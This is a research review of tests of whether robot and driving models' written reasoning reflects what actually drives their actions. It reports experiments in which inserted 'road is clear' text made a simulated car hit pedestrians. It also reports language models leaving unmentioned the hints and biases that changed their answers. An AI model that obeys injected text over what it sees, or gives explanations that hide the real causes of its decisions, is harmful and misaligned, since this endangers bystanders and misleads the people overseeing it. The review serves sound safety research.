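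The experiment also doesn't establish which part of the sentence mattered. Both hazard sentences begin with the command "Stop" and continue with a reason, and the experiment never gave v1.5 either part alone. The pedestrian and the car had similar effects, as they would if "Stop" caused most of the effect. If a hospital robot wrote "Stop, because there is a person in corridor A", the nurse would want to know whether the person was part of the decision, but a robot that responded only to the word "Stop" would pass the same test. An experimenter could check whether the reason matters by keeping the command and replacing the reason with an irrelevant one.

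### A clear road in the text and an obstacle ahead

The researchers then put obstacles on the simulated road and repeatedly inserted text into v1.5 telling it that the road was clear and that it should accelerate. The car stopped every time without the inserted text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane.

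Nguyen and colleagues explain this by proposing a threshold of visual salience (how much an obstacle stands out in the image), below which the text can override the visual signal. Four trials each are too few to distinguish the two pedestrian positions, so the evidence for a threshold comes mainly from comparing pedestrians, with seven crashes in eight trials, to the car, with none in four. But a car differs from a pedestrian in more than visibility, and the researchers say a full explanation would require varying size, distance and contrast.

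They see a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. People can learn something from text that influences the action, but a mistake in that text can cause a crash. Mistakes are harmless if the text has no influence, but then it is no use as an explanation. They suggest catching false statements before they reach the part of the network that plans the movement, or limiting the text's effect on safety-critical decisions. With the second option, the text would have least influence in emergencies, which are the cases people most want explained afterwards.

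ORION didn't use the meaning of its text, but a repeated word could shorten its planned path by nearly 4 m. This shows that a network can be both unfaithful and fragile, so ORION isn't a good example of the robust side of this trade-off.

Alpamayo's developers trained it on recordings of real roads. Licensing restrictions kept the Uber group from testing it on similar data, so the group used computer-generated scenes unlike anything in its training. The unfamiliar images probably weakened its vision and gave the text more influence than it would have on a real road, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of all the Alpamayo effects as upper bounds.

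They expect the directions to hold because the network's design lets the text influence the movement. This is only partly convincing, since R1 has the same design and barely responded. The design makes this influence possible, but its strength depends on training. The comparison between the models is also uneven, because ORION was trained on data from CARLA, so the test conditions were familiar to it.

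### Stopping the reasoning early

Instead of replacing the text, an experimenter can cut it short. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, did this with a robot arm that writes its reasoning in a fixed order before each action, starting with the task and a plan and ending with details such as the next movement and the visible objects. They forced the network to choose an action after only the first $i$ parts and compared it with the action it chose after all of them:

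$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

$A_i$ is the early action, $A$ is the final one, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers. Suppose the hospital robot would drive at 0.5 m/s and turn at 0.1 radians per second after writing only its plan, but at 0.4 and 0.6 after writing everything. The score is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Duan and colleagues call this "action faithfulness" and read a high score as a sign that the action depends on the later parts of the reasoning.

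Over 1,000 steps of simulated tasks, the score was notably low when the robot had written no reasoning, because its action without any text was already close to its final one. The researchers think this is probably because they built on OpenVLA, a model that acts without writing anything first, so the robot may have kept a way of choosing actions that bypasses its reasoning.

Cutting the text is a cruder test than replacing it because it changes the length as well as the content. ORION's response to "depicts" shows that length alone can change an action. A low score late in the sequence is also ambiguous, because the earlier text may already contain everything that affects the action. A high score shows that the action depends on something in the later text but doesn't identify what it is.

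The measure was a secondary check in a project to make such robots faster. The original system took about 5 seconds per step, and the fastest version took 0.7 seconds, partly because it acts without waiting for new reasoning. The fastest version's faithfulness scores were generally lower. A hospital robot built this way could display "corridor A clear" while turning away from a person who had just stepped into A. An evaluator would need to know when the robot wrote each sentence, or she might judge the turn against text written for an earlier image.

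### Swapping the names of objects

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tested a robot arm on ten simulated tasks that share one table with the same objects, including a stove, a bowl and a wine bottle. The image doesn't show whether the robot should turn on the stove or move the bottle, so the robot has to get the goal from words, either in the instruction or in the reasoning it writes. They swapped the names of objects in one or the other, for example changing every "stove" to "milk".

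| Instruction | Reasoning | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | Written by the robot from that instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Correct reasoning inserted | 59.3% |

Wrong names in the reasoning lowered the robot's performance by 20.8 percentage points. When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points, which is strong evidence that the robot used the reasoning. Before running this last condition, the researchers recorded a prediction that correct reasoning would recover nearly all of the loss and leave a gap of 5 to 15 points. The gap was 38 points, and they report the prediction as falsified. The reasoning guides the robot, but the instruction also guides it directly.

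The robot may also follow the altered text only when it names an object that is present. In five recorded runs of the stove task, the swap replaced "stove" with the name of another object. The robot still turned on the stove when the new name was the basket, the moka pot or the milk, none of which was on the table. In the other two runs the new name was the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it and failed the task. The altered reasoning in one of those runs ended by telling the robot to turn the knob on the cream cheese. Trinh and colleagues point out that five runs can only suggest a pattern. If it holds, the 20.8 points understate how much the robot depends on its text, because most of the substitute names referred to things it couldn't have found.

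In an earlier set of tests on forty tasks, swapping object names in the robot's stated reasoning lowered average success by 8.3 points. Reversing directions such as left and right, or reordering the sentences, made almost no difference. If the robot wrote "pick up the bowl on the left", its success depended on "bowl" but apparently not on "left". A sentence can therefore be faithful about the object but not about where the robot looked for it.

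The part of this network that chooses the movement can attend to all of the reasoning, including "left" and "right", but those words do not seem to affect its choice. This is another reason not to treat attention as evidence of a cause.

However, a robot that hesitated or took a longer path because of reversed directions would still count as successful if it finished the task in time. The planned distances in the driving experiments could reveal smaller effects than a measure of success can.

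The control was also weaker than in the driving experiments. Putting the robot's own reasoning back changed its next action by at most 0.024, compared with 0.126 for swapped names, but Trinh and colleagues checked this at a single moment and not over whole tasks. Some of the 20.8 points could therefore come from the insertion itself. The rescue also relied on inserted text, but it is less vulnerable to this objection because any damage from the insertion would have made the rescue look smaller.

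### Checking the action against the plan

A designer can also use the stated plan to choose the action. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, worked with a robot arm that usually planned correctly but didn't always carry out its plans. It might plan to pick up a tin of soup but grasp the cream cheese next to it. On familiar tasks, its plans were always correct, and most failures came from its movements.

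Their system works while the robot is running:

1. The robot writes the next step of its plan.
2. The network generates several candidate movements for that step.
3. A simulator predicts what each would lead to.
4. A separate vision-language model compares the predicted results with the plan.
5. The robot carries out the candidate that matches best.

This raised performance by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that required the robot to combine skills in new ways. Wu and colleagues describe the problem as a gap in "faithfulness", but they use the word differently, to mean that the result of a robot's action matches its plan. A plan and an action can match because both come from the same image, as they did in ORION.

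With their check, though, the text influences the action by design, because a verifier chooses among the candidates and a different plan can lead to a different choice. This makes a robot more predictable. If the hospital robot writes "use corridor B", the nurse can be more confident that it will take that corridor.

The verifier doesn't make the stated reason any more reliable. "Use corridor B, because there is a person in A" and "use corridor B, because the floor in A is wet" describe the same movement, so the verifier would accept the same candidate for both. The nurse would learn where the robot was going, but not whether its scanner worked.

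### Causes that the text never names

Suppose the hospital robot's stated reasoning is "Corridor B is the best available route. Turn right." An experimenter puts this text back unchanged, and the robot still turns right. She replaces it with "Corridor A is the best available route. Go straight on", and the robot drives into A. When she shuffles the words, the text no longer affects where the robot goes. The text passes the tests that ORION failed, because the robot's movement depends on what the words mean.

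The explanation still leaves out the person. If the network wrote the sentence because it had detected somebody in corridor A, the person caused the text, which then caused the turn. Replacing the text tests only whether the text affects the turn. The more the text controls the movement, the more convincing the result will look, even though the nurse has learned nothing about the person.

A cause can also affect the robot's action without appearing in the text. The robot might write about the person but turn partly because of a yellow sign on the wall. If the experimenter deletes the person from the text and the robot turns less sharply, she knows that the text accounts for part of the turn. The rest came from the image or the instruction, but she can't tell from this test which part of them caused it.

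She could add "there is a person in corridor A" to the text and see whether the robot responds. That would show how the robot responds to text that mentions a person, but not whether the person who was actually there had affected the original turn. She would also have to suspect the person before thinking to add the sentence. To find a cause that the robot never wrote down, she has to keep the text the same and change what is in front of the camera.

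## Tests that change the scene

An experimenter who changes the scene but keeps the robot's text the same can find only causes that bypass the text. If she erases the person from the camera image but keeps the text "Corridor B is the best available route", the hospital robot will probably still take B, because the text recommends it. She might conclude that the person played no part, although the network may have recommended B only because of the person.

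To catch this omission, she has to let the network write a new explanation. If it now writes "Corridor A is the best available route" and drives into A, the person affected the original choice of route, but the original text didn't mention them. She can also run the test in reverse by adding a person to an image of an empty corridor. If the robot changes its route, she checks whether the new text mentions the person.

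### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A self-driving car approaches a pedestrian, a parked van and a road sign. It brakes in 90% of runs on the original images, and its text gives the pedestrian and the sign as reasons. The experimenter removes one object at a time and runs the network again:

| Object removed | Chance of braking without it | Change | Named in the text |
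|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Van | 0.50 | 0.40 | No |
| Sign | 0.85 | 0.05 | Yes |

She counts an object as a cause if removing it changes the chance of braking by at least 0.1. The pedestrian and the van are then causes, and the text names one of the two, so its completeness (the share of causes named) is ½. It names two objects, of which only the pedestrian is a cause, so its precision (the share of named factors that were causes) is also ½. Both scores depend on the threshold:

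| Threshold | Objects that count as causes | Completeness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Pedestrian, van, sign | ⅔ | 1 |
| 0.1 | Pedestrian, van | ½ | ½ |
| 0.5 | Pedestrian | 1 | ½ |

A developer who chose the threshold after seeing the results could choose one that flatters the explanation. The same explanation looks complete at a threshold of 0.5, because the van it omits no longer counts as a cause, and precise at 0.03, because the sign it mentions does count.

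A low threshold also requires many runs. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the sign's effect is about 0.05, as large as the effect. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls to about 0.015.

Researchers can avoid setting a threshold by correlating the size of each object's effect with whether the text names the object. Here the correlation is 0.04, so the text was hardly more likely to name objects with larger effects. But three objects are too few for a reliable correlation, and the result doesn't identify the van as the missing cause.

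### Hints that language models use but don't mention

Researchers developed these tests on language models, where changing the input only requires editing text. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions in 2023, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

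In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that didn't acknowledge the hint was longer than reasoning that did, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low disclosure isn't a fixed property of reasoning models. Disclosure also depended on the type of hint, with models acknowledging 53.9% of the hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

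The result also depends on where an evaluator looks for the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but about 28.6% of their answers. A robot display that showed only the final answer could therefore leave out a cause that appeared in the reasoning. The method of classifying the text matters as well. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three methods produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

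*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) acknowledges that a hint test covers only one inserted cue, and that many other factors may affect the answer. A model could therefore score high by disclosing the hints while leaving out everything else that influenced its answers.

Researchers also disagree about whether an unmentioned hint makes reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems possible if, for instance, a hint prompts a model to check an option and the reasoning accurately records the check. But someone who asks why the model chose that option over another still needs to know about the hint, just as the nurse needs to know about the detection.

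### Comparing influence with mentions

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured how much facts already in the question influenced the answer, without inserting a cue. In one example, GPT-3.5 preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man for a nursing job in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, in 70% of trials. The explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

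Their method gives each fact, or "concept", two scores. For the first, another language model rewrites the question with a different value for the concept, and the researchers measure how much the distribution of answers changes:

$$\text{effect} = \text{average over } c' \text{ of } D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

$Y$ is the answer, $x$ is the original question, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the concept changed from $c$ to $c'$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, is 0 if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The second score is the share of explanations that imply the concept mattered. The correlation between the two scores measures faithfulness.

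One question described a rich man and a low-income man who were helping with a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but no explanation mentioned it. Their tasks had an effect of only 0.03, but every explanation mentioned them. The faithfulness score was −0.34, with a 90% credible interval from −0.92 to 0.28, so a single question gives only a rough estimate.

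It also mattered whether a detail was removed or swapped. When the question mentioned the men's wealth, GPT-4o almost always declined to choose and said the question was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. They suspect that the mention of wealth had triggered the model's safety training. Swapping the men's wealth would not have revealed this, because the question would still have mentioned it. Similarly, an experimenter has to empty corridor A to learn whether the robot would have driven through it with nobody there. Replacing the person with a linen trolley shows only whether the robot distinguishes the two.

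The method also found omissions in medical questions. In one case, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. Matton and colleagues tested only 30 questions from each of two datasets, so their results are stronger evidence that such omissions occur than evidence for any ranking of the models.

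Someone has to suggest which factors these tests should examine. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. A language model reads 30 example inputs and proposes factors that might affect the decisions. The software then creates pairs of inputs that differ in one factor and checks whether changing that factor shifts the decisions more often in one direction than the other. Among pairs with different decisions, if no more than 30% of the responses cite a significant factor, the software reports it as unmentioned.

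Adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 loan applications. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion. Arcuschin and colleagues don't count a factor as cited if the model just repeats it from the application. Their measure is stricter than a mention rate, which counts any mention of the object.

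### Removing objects from pictures

The causes a robot might leave out are often in its camera images, and models may be less likely to disclose those than causes in text. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that vision-language models rarely mentioned subtle biases in an image and mentioned explicit biases in the text more often.

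*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which eight models answered the same questions about photographs before and after objects were removed one at a time. The models' explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal greatly changed the probabilities of the answers, and named one whose removal changed them little. Explanations written after the answer matched these effects better than reasoning written before it. Reasoning written first can therefore still leave out objects that affect the answer.

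A simple score can hide omissions in these same tests. One score counts a failure only when removing the object changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the object. If removing it changes 5 answers out of 100 and none of those 5 explanations mentions it, the score is still 95%. The researchers therefore also report how often the explanation mentions the object when the answer changes, which in this example would be 0%.

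Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took an object that a model had named as relevant, removed it from every frame and camera view, and had the model write and plan again. They also edited the text directly, and concluded from both kinds of test that the models' reasoning was only weakly coupled to their driving.

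But removing only named objects tests for false mentions rather than omissions. In the invented example, it could show that the sign hardly mattered, but it would never remove the van. *What Do They See?* (2026) presents a set of driving images in which software has removed each detected object in turn, whether or not a model named it. This is closer to a test for omissions, although the software can't remove anything the detector missed.

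### When the scene can act only through the text

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call a robot's reasoning faithful if the scene affects its action only through the reasoning text. They distinguish this from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance but may not reflect how it chose its action.

Their driving planner writes a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a decision such as "yield" and "keep lane" ($z_3$), and then produces a path ($a$). With $o$ for what the car observes, the condition is

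$$p(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3)$$

The condition is that each part depends only on the one before it. If an experimenter changes the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the path has to turn right, whatever is in the image. She can also test whether the image affects the path directly by removing the pedestrian from the image and putting the original text back. If the path changes, the image has affected it directly and the condition fails.

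Taken literally, the condition is too strict for a car. The words "keep lane" don't specify how the road bends, so a planner that relied on them alone couldn't follow the road. A more practical version would apply only to the choice of manoeuvre and let the image guide the steering.

The condition also wouldn't rule out omissions, because the person's influence could pass entirely through a sentence that doesn't mention the person, such as "Corridor B is the best available route".

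Training a model on interventions of this kind is impractical, so Foutter and colleagues check whether the parts are consistent with one another. They compare the image with the description, the description with the justification, the justification with the decision, and the path with both the decision and the justification. A text passes only if all five pairs are consistent.

They argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. It isn't sufficient because the image could determine the text and the path separately, as it could in ORION. Their proof that it is necessary also assumes that each part follows from the meaning of the one before. A network that always turned left after writing "turn right" would meet the condition in the equation but fail the consistency check. ORION's response to a repeated meaningless word suggests that this assumption can fail in practice.

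Before training their own planner, Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples, one from before reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and one from after. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers compared the planned paths with the path a human driver had taken. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the text was no better or had become worse. The researchers call the link between text quality and path improvement inconclusive. With 200 samples split among several categories, some categories have few samples, and a better path without better text doesn't show whether the path depended on the text.

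They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to recognise inconsistent pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled its training examples, and on a sample of 100 texts it agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio is a smaller model, with an accuracy of 78% to 94% after adjustment for unequal numbers of consistent and inconsistent examples. Its reward for a text is

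$$r = \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log P_e(\text{consistent})$$

With all five probabilities at 0.9, the reward is about −0.5. If one falls to 0.01, the reward drops to about −5, so four good pairs can't make up for a contradiction.

The researchers trained versions of the planner with different rewards and tested them on about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany:

| Reward | All five pairs consistent | Description fits the image | Path fits the justification |
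|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Accurate path | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Agreement with reference reasoning | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The planner trained with Pinocchio produced the most consistent texts, but its paths were about 4% less accurate than those of the planner rewarded for accuracy alone. Gemini also graded these results, so some of the gain could come from matching Gemini's preferences. The description check seems to test for invented details, since it labels a bad description "hallucinated". A description that left out a pedestrian but was otherwise accurate might well pass.

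In the last experiment, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini add a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 driving images. Gemini then judged whether the planner recognised the hazard in its text, whether it responded to the hazard in its path, and whether the text and path were consistent.

| | Text responded | Path responded | Consistent response overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
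| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues report a 1.6-fold overall improvement, but this is about five scenes against three. The planner trained with Pinocchio also provides evidence of omissions. Its path changed appropriately in 21 scenes, but its text fully identified the hazard in only 12, so the text fell short in at least nine scenes where the path changed. Some of those path changes might have occurred by chance or because the edited image looked odd. The researchers hadn't trained any of the models on AI-generated images, and they treat the results as a sign of the effect's direction rather than a measure of driving ability.

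### Causes that nobody would think to name

A robot can learn to respond to something that has no sensible connection with its task. Many robots learn by imitation, in which a network learns to reproduce the actions in recordings of people. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to brake from images that include the car's dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the driver's braking from the light without learning anything about pedestrians, but when the network is driving, the light won't come on until the car has already braked.

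Tests on more recordings wouldn't expose this mistake, because the light and the braking would still go together. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment, run in a realistic video game, that compared networks with and without the car's earlier positions as input. The network given those positions predicted the recorded driving better. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions on average, though the number of collisions varied widely. De Haan and colleagues take this as strong evidence of causal confusion.

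*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common failure called the copycat problem, in which the network relies on its own previous action. A network can also rely on an ordinary object. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl may locate the cup by looking at the bowl.

The hospital robot could have the same problem. Suppose it learned from recordings of porters who avoided corridor A when visitors were there, and the ward door was always open during visiting hours. It might learn to avoid A whenever the door was open. If it also learned to explain itself from the porters' remarks, it would write "there are people in corridor A". An evaluator who removed the people from the image would find that the robot still avoided A, but she would have no obvious reason to try closing the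 door.

People can't determine which causes a robot left out just by listing relevant objects. An automated search like Arcuschin and colleagues' has a similar limit, because the language model proposes factors that could plausibly matter. *CausalAgents* (2022) goes further: it deletes road users labelled as having no effect on how a car should drive, and checks whether a traffic-prediction model's output changes. An experimenter looking for omitted causes could likewise remove things that ought not to matter, including doors, signs and patches of wall.

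### Unnatural images and missing repeats

An edited image can change a robot's behaviour simply because it looks unnatural. If a pedestrian is blacked out, the robot might respond to the black shape. *What Do They See?* favours realistic inpainting, in which an image generator fills the gap with plausible background. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate three removal methods from 1 to 5. The best averaged 4.61, and the other two averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The best method scored higher because it removed shadows, reflections and glare as well as the object. The researchers also discarded unsuccessful edits, such as one that removed a vehicle but left the red glow of its tail lights.

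A convincing image can still contain small traces of editing. As a control, *Counterfactual Tests* put images through the same editor without removing anything, which changed the models' answers less than removing an object did. Another check is to repeat the test with a different editor. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this when comparing people's and models' descriptions of scenes, and its main findings held with both editors.

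The rest of the robot's input can also reveal the removed object. Manalu and colleagues erased objects from the images but kept the record of the car's recent movement. If the car had already slowed for a pedestrian, that record would still show it slowing, and a network with the copycat problem might continue to brake. The pedestrian would then seem to have had little effect. Testing a hospital robot with a camera and a laser scanner would require matching changes to the data from both. It may be easier to ask a porter to stand in corridor A and then leave, which changes every sensor's reading at once.

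Removing one object at a time also misses how objects work together. In the invented example, the three effects add up to 1.25, although the car braked in only 90% of runs before anything was removed. Some of the braking must therefore have needed at least two of the objects, as it might if the pedestrian was stepping out from behind the van. If either of two objects is enough on its own, as with the person and the wet floor, removing one at a time shows no effect. An explanation that correctly named either one would then be marked down for a false mention. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once. But testing every pair in a scene with 20 objects would take 19,000 runs, at 100 runs for each of the 190 pairs.

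Finally, nobody can repeat a real event exactly. By the time someone asks about a robot's detour, the person in the scene has left and the light has changed. If the robot saved its sensor data and software, an experimenter can rerun the decision, but she needs a simulator to estimate what would have happened next. Even a rerun with nothing removed from the scene may produce a different action, because the network uses random numbers.

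Effects measured over many runs don't show for certain what caused a single action. In the invented scene, the car brakes in 90 of 100 runs with the van, and would brake in about 50 without it. The van therefore made the difference in at least 40 of the 90 stops, and in at most 50, because the car would fail to brake in only about 50 runs without it. This puts the chance that the van made the difference in any one stop between 44% and 56%. If the developers had saved the random numbers along with the images, the experimenter could repeat that one decision with only the van removed.
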